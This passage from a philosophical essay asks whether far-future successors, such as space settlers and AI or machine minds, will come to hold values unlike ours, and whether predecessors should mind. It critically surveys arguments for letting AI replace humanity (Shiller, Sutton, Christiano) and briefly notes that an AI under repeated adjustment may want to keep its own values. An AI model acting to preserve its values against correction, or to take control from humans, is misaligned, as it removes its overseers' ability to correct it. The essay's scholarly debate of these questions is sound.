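Settlers at opposite edges of the Galaxy with one-year generations would go through more than 400 times as many generations between sending a message and receiving a reply as people have since farming began. A new norm could arise, spread and be forgotten before the first objection arrived, so the two sides could not correct each other while a change was under way.

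The waiting times follow from well-established physics, but the length of a generation is conjecture, and it matters as much as the distance. Minds that redesigned themselves daily would go through nearly 7,700 generations while waiting for an answer from Epsilon Eridani, whereas minds that each lived for 10,000 years would go through only 20 while waiting for one from across the Galaxy. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012) suggests that interstellar communities may be possible if their member cultures last for hundreds of thousands or millions of years. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), which models how settlement spreads, says it is hard to see how a galactic culture could arise among individuals who don't live much longer than a century.

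Travellers could also experience less time by flying close to the speed of light. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) analyses a whole civilisation living on such ships and meeting at agreed points. Each trip would cover about 20,000 light years and take 20 years on board, so a traveller could cross the Galaxy in a century of ship time. A civilisation that commanded the full power of a Sun-like star could drive tens of thousands of these ships. If each generation lasted one year, about 100 generations would pass on board during a crossing, instead of the 100,000 that would pass without time dilation.

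But this limits divergence only among the people on board. Reiss and Feng imagine ships propelled by automatic stations at stars along the route, and those stations would age 20,000 years during each trip. The travellers would depend on machines that had had more time to change than has passed since humans were foragers.

### Contact between galaxies

The expansion of the universe eventually ends contact between distant galaxies altogether. Olson (2022) works out how much conversation remains possible in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*. Light that leaves today can reach only galaxies that now lie within about 16.6 billion light years. Olson treats this as a travel budget. A ship that flies to a galaxy at distance R, at a fraction v of the speed of light, uses up R/v of the budget, and each later signal between the colony and home uses up another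 R. The number of signals they can exchange is therefore:

n = 16.6/R − 1/v

R is in billions of light years. The nearest large galaxy outside our own group is about 6 million light years away, which allows roughly 2,770 signals before the end of time. For a large cluster of galaxies 230 million light years away, the number falls to about 70. If the settlers spread at 26% of the speed of light, those in half of the territory they eventually fill will never be able to get a signal home. At nearly the speed of light, that share rises to seven eighths. Those at home could send instructions after the ships bound for these regions for a while, but would never learn whether anyone had followed them.

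Olson then asks who would settle galaxies too distant to ever send a signal home. An agent that cared only about its home galaxy would gain nothing from such colonies, so it would stop at the limit. For that restraint to hold, every colony would have to keep the same values over enormous times and distances. If each new colony found its own reason to settle the next galaxy, expansion would continue however much values drifted. Unlike the signal counts, which are calculated, these motives are conjecture. Still, they give a sound reason not to infer that colonies share values just because they all expand in the same way.

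### Who can reach whom?

Recent quantitative work mostly asks which civilisations could be in contact. *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) builds on an earlier model, which scattered N civilisations at random over a disc with a radius of 50,000 light years. If each can communicate for L years, the expected number of others within reach of its signals is:

η = N (L / 50,000)²

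If civilisations last 1,000 years, the Galaxy must contain 2,500 of them for each to have, on average, one neighbour within reach, but if they last 10,000 years, 25 are enough. As η rises, the Galaxy passes from isolation to scattered contact and then to a connected network. *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) adds the requirement that civilisations exist at the right times, and assumes that every civilisation that receives a message passes it on.

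Neither model has a variable for values, and the second does not account for whether anyone would want to forward a message. The models can show when mutual correction is impossible, but not how fast cultures change or whether a culture would listen to its neighbours. The same formula could apply to settlements from Earth if they were scattered at random, but real settlers would probably cluster.

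An earlier simulation, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan 2016), comes closer to modelling shared norms. It counted a civilisation as part of a group if the group's founder could influence it from the start. With 500 civilisations, a single group formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average and arose close together in time. Otherwise the Galaxy contained several "cliques", and even one very old civilisation could not unite them. Settlements from Earth would have an advantage over these civilisations, because they would start with shared norms and need contact only to maintain them.

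### Torres and Ćirković on divergence and war

The philosopher Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, argued in 2018 that settling space could make human extinction more likely. In a summary for Nautilus, Torres wrote that the different environments of other planets and spacecraft would drive natural selection in different directions. Settlers would also alter their own bodies and brains, probably with much larger effects, and might develop unfamiliar emotions and ways of thinking. Their languages, religions and governments would diverge too. Eventually the resulting species would struggle to understand one another's motives, and some might doubt that others were conscious.

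Torres expects distrust and then arms races to follow, because a neighbour's defences can look like preparations for attack. A common government couldn't keep the peace, because its police would arrive decades or millennia late. Deterrence might also fail, because a victim might never discover which of billions of species had attacked it.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He accepts that settlement will bring diversity but denies that diversity must lead to war. He also thinks Torres treats very different distances alike. Delays of hours within the Solar System are trivial, and delays of years or decades between nearby stars resemble those that ancient empires coped with. Only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. Attackers would face terrible logistics, defenders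 could destroy whatever the attackers came to seize, and billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. Ćirković adds that much of the same diversity would arise on Earth without any space travel, so preventing it would require a repressive government here.

He is right about the distances, and his account of the logistics is plausible but untested. His claim that machine or heavily altered successors would lose the urge to fight is weaker. He assumes they will leave natural selection behind, yet elsewhere in the reply he relies on selection to eliminate minds with pointless goals. If selection continues, it could favour aggression in some places.

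Torres and Ćirković disagree about war, but both think values would diverge. Torres mostly predicts that settlers' values will become opaque to other settlers, which doesn't make them alien in the strict sense. If Ćirković is right that defence is easy, divergence may last longer, because no settlement could conquer the others and impose its values on them.

### Would the settlers be machines?

Steven Dick, an astronomer and historian of science, argued in *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003) that long-lived intelligence tends to become postbiological. He reasoned that cultural change outpaces biological change over long periods. Under what he called the intelligence principle, knowledge and intelligence drive cultural evolution, so a society that can improve its intelligence will do so. Since other civilisations could be billions of years older than ours, most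 may have become machines long ago.

The astronomer Martin Rees reaches a similar view in a chapter for BBVA OpenMind. He thinks the long-range future inevitably lies with machines, because brains face chemical and metabolic limits that computers do not. He expects people who settle Mars to alter themselves to suit it, which might be the first step towards a new species. Travel between stars would be for near-immortal successors, who wouldn't mind a journey of thousands of years. He says that whatever watches the Sun die six billion years from now will be as different from us as we are from a bug.

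Both views are conjectures. Dick's principle could fail if societies chose to limit their own intelligence, and Rees's comparison concerns what successors will be like, not whether we would approve of what they want. But machine settlers would widen the range of possible outcomes in both directions. A machine could redesign itself thousands of times while waiting for a reply, or it could store an exact copy of its mind and wait a million years without changing.

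### Four kinds of settlement

How far settlements diverge therefore depends largely on whether they fix their values before departure, using the lock-in methods described earlier, and whether they stay in contact afterwards. The table gives the likely course of divergence in each case and the assumption it depends on.

| | They stay in contact | They lose contact |
|---|---|---|
| Values fixed before departure | Never starts, if the fixing works and no message can undo it | Never starts, if the founders' values already settle every new case; otherwise it starts and may level off |
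| Values left free | Levels off, if news arrives quickly enough and each side is still moved by it | Grows without limit, unless similar circumstances pull the settlements towards the same values |

Settlements that fixed their values and stayed in contact could compare their records and repair errors. But contact would also expose them to each other's arguments, and Ćirković expects that persuasive ideas would spread more easily by radio than by warship. A settlement determined to keep its values might therefore stop listening, and would then have no other settlement to help repair its errors.

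Without contact between settlements, rare failures to preserve values add up. Suppose 1,000 settlements each have a one in a million chance per century of losing their original values. After a million years, about ten will have lost them, and after 100 million years about 630. Settlements that keep their original values could still disagree about a case the founders never considered, such as how to count copies of an uploaded mind. If each then stuck to its ruling, their disagreement would stay about the same size.

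For free values, the two random-walk models used earlier give a rough idea of scale. Two settlements that start with the same values and drift independently, with no pull towards any optimum, will typically be about 632 steps apart after 200,000 generations. If a pull towards a shared optimum closes 1% of each settlement's distance from it every generation, they will be only about 10 steps apart. If the pull is towards two different optima 100 steps apart, the gap will level off at about 100 steps. Nobody knows how strong the pull would be or whether there would be one.

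Contact between settlements could also pull their values towards each other. Suppose each of two settlements takes a random step in its values every generation and also closes 1% of the gap between them. If news arrived instantly, the gap would level off at about 7 steps. But after 200,000 generations, the midpoint between them would typically be about 316 steps from where they began. So even excellent communication among successors would not keep their values close to those of their predecessors.

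News from other settlements would arrive late. With one-year generations, a report from Epsilon Eridani would describe its senders as they were ten or eleven generations earlier. A report from across the Galaxy would be 100,000 generations old, and its senders' values would typically have drifted about a hundred times as far in transit as those at Epsilon Eridani, if nothing had pulled them back. Whether such old news would influence anyone is conjecture. Perhaps values would vary as dialects do, with each settlement understanding its neighbours while those at opposite edges had almost nothing in common.

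Settlements also need not all make the same choice. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, warn against a "monocultural fallacy" in explanations for why we see no aliens. An explanation that relies on some typical behaviour, such as a dislike of travel, fails if even one species behaves differently. The same caution applies to forecasts about settlers, because if they found thousands of settlements over many centuries, a few with free values and no contact would be enough to start open-ended divergence.

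### What could limit it?

Physics is the same everywhere, so all settlements will need energy and matter, and they may well develop similar engines and computers. This limits their methods more than their aims, because the same technology can serve very different goals.

An end to new technology would do more to limit divergence. If values change partly because inventions keep altering which ways of life succeed, as Morris argues, that source of change would stop once nothing important was left to invent. Settlements that had reached the same technical limit would also live in more similar conditions. But values can also drift randomly without new inventions, so two societies with the same technology could still slowly come to want different things.

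Common selection pressures might limit divergence more tightly. Ćirković compares a mind that wants as many spaceships as possible with one that wants as many paper clips. Starting with equal resources, the first would easily outcompete the second, so he expects only a small part of the range of possible values to survive selection. This is most plausible at the edge of settlement, where Hanson, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, also expects competition to make lineages alike. Values could vary more behind the edge, where selection may be weak. Successors in a Galaxy full of spaceship maximisers would also have values very similar to one another's but very different from ours.

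A settlement's founders may have a lasting influence on it. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) expects "extreme cultural drift" among settlements that can't communicate quickly, but also expects them to inherit much from their first settlers, which makes the choice of those settlers important. The random walk without a pull gives some support to both claims, because an early difference between two founding groups persists on average, though the changes from later steps may eventually be much larger.

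Settlers could also make agreements before they leave. If a settlement 10,000 light years away broke its promise, Earth would not find out for 10,000 years, and any response would take at least as long to arrive. An agreement would therefore last only if the settlers and their successors still wanted to keep it, which means fixing at least that part of their values. A narrow promise, such as never creating minds that suffer, might be easier to preserve than a whole way of life, because fewer new situations would make its meaning unclear. It could rule out some of the worst outcomes while leaving everything else free to change.

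## Should predecessors mind if their successors value other things?

Asking settlers for a promise that binds them for thousands of years makes sense only if people on Earth have good reason to care what the settlers value. Most people probably feel they have such a reason. But everyone alive today is also a successor, and few of us wish our predecessors had kept the future for people more like themselves.

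### The backward test

Suppose a group of foragers 12,000 years ago could have foreseen the modern world, with its bosses, hoarded wealth and caged hens, and could have prevented it by destroying all the seed their neighbours had begun to plant. Should they have done so because the modern world's values differed from theirs?

Someone who answers yes thinks that predecessors may act on their own values even at the expense of everyone who would have come later. This view is consistent, but it implies that the foragers should have acted on their values at our expense, and that we may now do the same to our successors.

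People who answer no may think that modern values are better than those of foragers, but they then need a standard beyond their own approval, because any successor could approve of itself in the same way. Others may think that no generation should decide what later ones will want, but that principle would also rule out preventing a future of creatures who want only to cause suffering. Others may think that foragers, if they had understood the modern world, would have liked enough of it to let it happen. This reason doesn't apply to successors whom a predecessor would still detest after understanding them.

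Hanson appeals to a similar test when he asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to replace us with people more like them. Carlsmith replies that being glad proves very little, since almost anyone is glad to have been created with the values they have. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks the better question is whether the Greeks themselves, after thinking it over, would approve of having let our values become so different from theirs. A traditional answer is that they would, because if we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he would come to agree and would see that preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

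Aristotle might have been hard to persuade that slavery is wrong, since he defends it in the *Politics* even though he reports that some people already thought it contrary to nature. But their objection also shows that Greeks could reach the modern view on their own.

Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. Carlsmith says Hanson seems to believe both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection and that we should copy their restraint. Anyone who follows that advice should expect to be horrified by their own successors. However, the cause of a change doesn't determine what a predecessor would think of it. Approval of women's paid work may have spread mainly because offices needed staff, but a forager woman who had never reasoned her way to that view might still approve.

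The foragers could have had good reason to regret the coming of farming and still have had no right to starve their neighbours to stop it. So someone can think that predecessors should mind what their successors value without thinking that predecessors may do whatever it takes to control those values.

### Does natural selection give us a reason?

In his Quillette essay, Hanson also argues that we should favour our descendants, however strange, and he counts future AIs among them. Natural selection favours instincts that lead creatures to help their descendants, even very different ones, so he calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight descendants because they are strange.

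But an evolutionary mistake need not be a moral one. A couple who use contraception all their lives make an evolutionary mistake, but few people think they have done wrong. A conqueror who fathers hundreds of children by his captives succeeds by the same standard. To reach a moral conclusion, Hanson needs the further premise that we should do what selection rewards, which hardly anyone would accept in general.

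He may intend a more modest version of the argument. If people fear AI because of an instinct that evolved to protect them from rival groups, and AIs are their descendants, then the instinct is misfiring. This would weaken one cause of the fear. But it wouldn't affect someone who has thought about what a particular successor would do with the world and found nothing in it that she values.

The argument also has a problem even if we accept its premises. If "genes" include culture, as Hanson says, then descendants who differ greatly from us must carry few of our genes. If each generation kept 90% of what it inherited from us, less than 10% would be left after 22 generations. So even someone who wanted only to pass on as many of these genes as possible would have reason to keep the changes small.

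Hanson offers the analogy of someone who wants to forbid anyone to leave Earth because space is much bigger, so its inhabitants will eventually dominate and might kill everyone back home. Hanson says this is a mistake because there are no space people yet, so it makes no evolutionary sense to side with one kind of descendant against another. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. This exception could cover many people, since anyone may suspect that machines will preserve other people's values but not her own. Much of the analogy's appeal also comes from assuming that the settlers would be human.

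*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues for tolerance without appealing to evolution. Barnett expects that AIs without human preferences will probably still be conscious, and that they will largely share our social and moral concepts because they learn from human data. He would therefore be happy to give them some control over the future, as he would with human children. This is easier to accept than giving them all of it, because their predecessors would keep a share. Carlsmith agrees that people have often mistaken difference for danger, but adds that liberal tolerance has always had conditions, and that it is reasonable to hold your babies close if a man who likes killing babies comes to power.

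### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that leaving out human vices will be fairly easy. The argument then has four steps.

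1. It is wrong to make ourselves slightly better off at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice also changes which people will exist.
2. If so, we should also make future generations much better off when we can do it at a comparatively small cost to ourselves.
3. Human lives are far from the best possible, because we age, want things we can't have and are cruel to one another. Artificial creatures could have much better lives, and could use the same resources more efficiently.
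4. We should therefore let our species end and leave the resources to them.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. People usually think harming someone is worse than failing to help her, which would let them accept the first step and reject the second. But our choices about climate or technology affect who meets whom and which children they have, so people in a polluted future can't complain that they would have been better off in a clean one, where they would not exist. We can only choose between one group with worse lives and a different group with better lives. Shiller argues that a rule against choosing the worse level is hard to tell apart from a rule in favour of choosing the better one.

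Shiller rules out force, and his proposal doesn't require anybody to die early, since each generation could simply be smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, eight billion people would fall to about seven in 30 generations, or 750 years. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Shiller calls replacement the "good and decent" thing to do but not an obligation, and he says people may have a right to go on having natural children.

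One objection is that struggle and imperfection make life valuable. Shiller replies that humans are unlikely to have exactly the best amount of either, and that designers could give artificial creatures whatever amount was best for them. Another objection is that people could improve themselves instead, but he expects building from scratch to be easier and human bodies to always need a lot of land and food. Others value humanity for the variety it adds. He answers that artificial creatures could vary much more than humans do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

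If someone later designed creatures that could live better still, the first artificial generation would have the same reason to make way for them, and so on with no obvious end. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* cites a related worry from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined "utility monsters" that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. A theory that counts only total well-being seems to require sacrificing everyone else to them. Shiller avoids the worst version of this problem because he would sacrifice no living person, but he would still give the future to whoever could get the most well-being out of it.

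Shiller's second step applies only if we would lose comparatively little. People who regard the end of humanity as a terrible loss can say this condition fails. He considers this attachment to humanity understandable but compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race, so his argument depends heavily on whether that comparison is right.

Someone could accept Shiller's whole argument for replacing human beings without welcoming alien values. The artificial creatures he describes are caring, loyal, wise and good-humoured, traits that humans admire and often lack, so they would pass the rating test by design.

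### Worthy successors

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, takes a similarly welcoming view with fewer conditions. In a 2023 talk he said that succession from humanity to AI was inevitable, and that people should prepare for it but not fear it. He has since suggested that we can choose whether to see such minds as our offspring and be proud of them. But people can have reason to regret something they are sure will happen. And even if some succession is inevitable, that doesn't settle which successor comes, or when.

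The podcaster Daniel Faggella calls a successor worthy if it is so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he asks Hanson what such a successor would need to be like. Hanson answers that it must be adaptive, which fits his fears about cultural drift. Adaptability may well be necessary, because a successor that can't last won't preserve anything, but it isn't enough, since Shulman's Locusts would be very adaptive. If "we would gladly prefer it" is the standard, Faggella is asking people to apply the rating test before they hand over power, and someone deeply afraid of AI could agree to that.

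Christiano has tried to make the standard more exact. He calls an AI that doesn't share our aims a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an AI that does share them and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an AI that shares our aims is worth 100, a good successor must be worth at least 90. He guesses that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to make them share our aims, though he says more thought could change this estimate greatly. That would put the average for such AIs at about 25, but some particular AIs might still qualify.

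He distinguishes between an AI whose own life is worth caring about and an AI that wants good things. We might owe kindness to the first and still be appalled by what it planned to do with the galaxies. He thinks what an AI wants matters much more over the long run. He also suspects that people are hopeful about AI because they compare it to a child. They could just as well compare it to a company and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space to maximise something like profit. A system like that might be better than real people at seeming human, and anyone who objected would look heartless.

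Christiano thinks the most promising unaligned successor is a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation of something like the early Earth. Its builders would wait until it was nearly as advanced as their own, then tell it the truth and hand over control. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap homes, which Christiano thinks would be much better for them all than each running a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations would accept a new home without giving up their own, so the builders would hand over control only to a civilisation that would have done the same for others. Christiano admits the idea is wildly impractical. A commenter adds that predicting how an alien society would behave might be as hard as making an AI share our values. Another points out that anyone who would trust such a civilisation must expect its values to agree with ours on some level.

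The AI researcher Nate Soares is less optimistic about evolved aliens. He thinks that giving the universe to a randomly chosen alien species would probably be much better than leaving it empty, but far worse than a future guided by human values that people had thought through. One reason is his rough personal guess that, even if his understanding of consciousness contains no big mistakes, there is only about a 25–33% chance that many advanced species are conscious. Christiano has a weak intuition that a civilisation's value doesn't depend on very detailed facts about its history, but Soares suspects that consciousness itself arose from an accident of our history.

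Others think both the hope and the fear rest on caricatures. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a forum post that answers Christiano, argues that many pessimists have a stereotype in mind, usually the paperclipper. Its evidence includes a Twitter poll, which is a weak guide to why people hold their beliefs. But if the post is right, some of the disagreement is about what machines will want rather than how much a predecessor should mind.

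### Taking our own side

Shiller and Christiano both judge successors mainly by how good their world would be. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the idea that people must justify their loyalty to humanity from a neutral point of view. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who know our history well and conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams thought that the right question would then be "Which side are you on?", and that a human who weighed up the aliens' case and sided with them would have misunderstood the situation.

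An obvious reply is that racists ask the same question. Williams answered that racists seldom offer a person's race as a reason in itself, and usually invent other reasons, such as that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous. By contrast, people openly give "She's a human being" as a reason for rescuing a stranger, and feel no need to justify it further. This may describe how people talk, but it doesn't show that they are right. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an AI that didn't differ from us in any morally relevant way would deserve similar consideration, and that we might owe it more than we owe a human stranger because we had made it. Williams could accept a duty to treat such a being well and still deny that we must leave the world to it.

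The backward test has an odd result for Williams. Foragers and modern people are on the same side because both are human, but his argument would apparently have allowed our small-brained ancestors of five million years ago, if they had been able to think about it, to prevent us from existing. He could accept this calmly, because he didn't think the universe had a point of view from which our existence was better than theirs. His loyalty to humanity gives less guidance about gradual change, since it isn't clear which side an upload or a heavily altered great-grandchild would be on.

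In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, by which he means improving people's abilities far beyond anything now possible for humans. His argument relies on what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. A being who thought a million times faster than we do might rightly have no use for a slow conversation over dinner. Its own experiences might be wonderful, but they would not be a good reason for a human to give up the conversation.

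Growing up is a difficulty for this view. A six-year-old who loves building dens would be dismayed to hear that she will one day prefer reading the news, but we don't think she should try to stay six. Agar needs to explain why that change is acceptable when a further change of the same size is not. He can reply that adulthood is part of a human life, but that will persuade only those who already think humanity is the right place to stop.

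Samuel Scheffler defends attachment in a way that depends less on species. In lectures in 2015 and a book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argued that we care about the future mainly because of what we already value, not because of a general duty to create as much well-being as possible. He says that valuing something involves more than believing it is valuable. A man may think many antique rugs are fine, but he has special reasons to look after the one that has been in his family for generations. People who value music, science or a particular place similarly have reasons to want later generations who will keep them going.

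Scheffler draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of existing valuable things. Suppose someone could destroy a thing worth 5 units of value and replace it with a thing worth 10. A person who cares only about total value will think this is as good as keeping the first thing and adding another worth 5. Cohen thought that most of us would regret the destruction, and would be right to. If this applies to humanity, we would have reason not to replace ourselves with Shiller's artificial creatures even if their lives would be better than ours.

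But being attached to something doesn't show that it is good. A Greek landowner could be attached to a household run by slaves, believe it was valuable, and want it to last forever. In a review of Scheffler's book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves objects to any suggestion that we should protect quadrillions of future people because doing so makes our own lives feel more worthwhile. She also thinks he describes what matters to people without showing what ought to matter to them.

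Scheffler's view might even support artificial successors. The philosopher John Danaher accepts Scheffler's idea of a "collective afterlife", that our lives get some of their meaning from the expectation that others like us will live on after we die. He argues that artificial offspring, with a mixture of human and non-human qualities, could help provide that afterlife. Whether this would satisfy someone depends on what she is attached to. A mathematician who wants theorem-proving to continue might be happy with artificial heirs, but a woman who wants her family to continue might not.

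### Lewis on power over descendants

Even if predecessors have good reason to mind what their successors value, they may not be entitled to choose those values for them. C. S. Lewis warned against this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis argued that every gain in humanity's power over nature gives some people power over others, and earlier generations power over later ones. He imagined an age, perhaps the hundredth century, that can shape its descendants however it likes. Those descendants may have marvellous machines, but they will be "weaker, not stronger", because their ancestors have already decided how they will use those machines. Within that age, only a few hundred people, the "conditioners", will make the decisions.

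Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought they used to do so in a different spirit. A Roman father who believes that dying for one's country is noble, and teaches his son so, passes on what he takes to be a truth that binds them both. If he doesn't believe it but teaches it because such sons are useful, he is conditioning the boy. Lewis compared the first father to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, and the second to a poultry-keeper. He believed in an objective moral law, and thought that without it all shaping of later generations would be conditioning.

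Carlsmith thinks this concept of tyranny is much too broad. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paper clips, and you divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. Alice never exists, so this is unlike breaking into her house and altering her brain. Foreseeing what Bob will choose doesn't make him less free, either. He still thinks his choices over and acts on his own reasons, just as he would if chance had produced him.

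This answer doesn't justify everything, though. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The dictator hasn't altered anyone's mind, and each copy is glad to exist, but it still looks like tyranny. The distinction also blurs in practice. A small child has no settled values for her parents to respect, so they must shape her to some extent. And developers adjust an AI system repeatedly rather than creating it in one step, so at some stage it may have values of its own that it would prefer to keep.

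Altering an existing mind may sometimes be justified. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to shoot five children, and you can stop him only with a dart that will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it, since you would be allowed to kill the man, but that you may not fire it at a law-abiding neighbour who quietly stacks boxes of paper clips in her yard. Firing the dart at the Nazi is justified because he is about to kill people, not because his values differ from yours. So a successor's strange tastes are a weaker reason for interfering with it than its readiness to kill or rob.

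Declining to steer later values is not neutral, because it leaves them to chance, selection, and anyone still trying to control them. Carlsmith replies to Hanson that if values would otherwise drift until the future was worthless to us, we have a reason to exert more control. That need not mean fixing today's opinions in place, with the dangers of early lock-in. But he is uneasy about where this reasoning leads. He says his unease grows if value is fragile, because every group would then have a reason to seize control from every other group, including its own grandchildren.

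### Changes that a predecessor would endorse

Soares fears that machines will leave a wasteland, but he also says he doesn't want to impose his present values on the future forever. He hopes his descendants will have goals that baffle him, as children's goals have always baffled their parents, and that people will befriend silicon minds. He expects most of his ideas about a good future to look quaint one day. These hopes are compatible with his fear if he wants future values to grow out of ours rather than be unrelated to them.

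One way to draw this line is to ask whether the predecessor would endorse the change after learning the facts, understanding the successor's reasons and having plenty of time to think, without anyone tampering with her judgement. An ancient Greek who came to see why slavery was wrong would endorse its abolition, but almost nobody would endorse a universe of paper clips. The test also allows unplanned changes, as long as the predecessor would endorse them.

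A less extreme case is harder to judge. Suppose that over several centuries, without being forced, people stop loving their own children more than other people's. Families share nurseries, some parents choose small genetic changes that reduce jealousy, and eventually every adult feels for all the children in town what a mother now feels for her own. No child goes unloved, and people no longer hoard wealth for their heirs. But no child is anyone's favourite, and when one dies, everyone in town grieves equally.

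A mother today can fully understand this world, but her judgment of it may depend on what she considers first. If she starts with orphans, she may decide that her special love was a way of making sure each child had somebody, and that her successors have found a better way. If she starts by imagining her daughter as a grown woman who sees her own baby as one among hundreds, she may decide that something precious in itself has been lost. She could reason without error either way, and her present values may not determine which conclusion she would finally reach. One of Christiano's commenters suggests asking whether you could imagine wanting what the successor wants if only inessential facts about you were different. But to apply this test, the mother would already need to know whether her special love for her daughter is an essential fact about her, which is what she is trying to decide.

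In this case the test may give no answer, and she would have to decide how to act without one. The new world is full of love, so she would be wrong to fight it as she might fight a paperclipper. She can still bring up her own children in the old way, argue with her neighbours, and ask that some towns stay as they are so that later generations can compare the two ways of life. Her doubt is a poor reason to stop her neighbours by force, but it does give them a reason to keep the change reversible, since she may be right about what everyone would lose.
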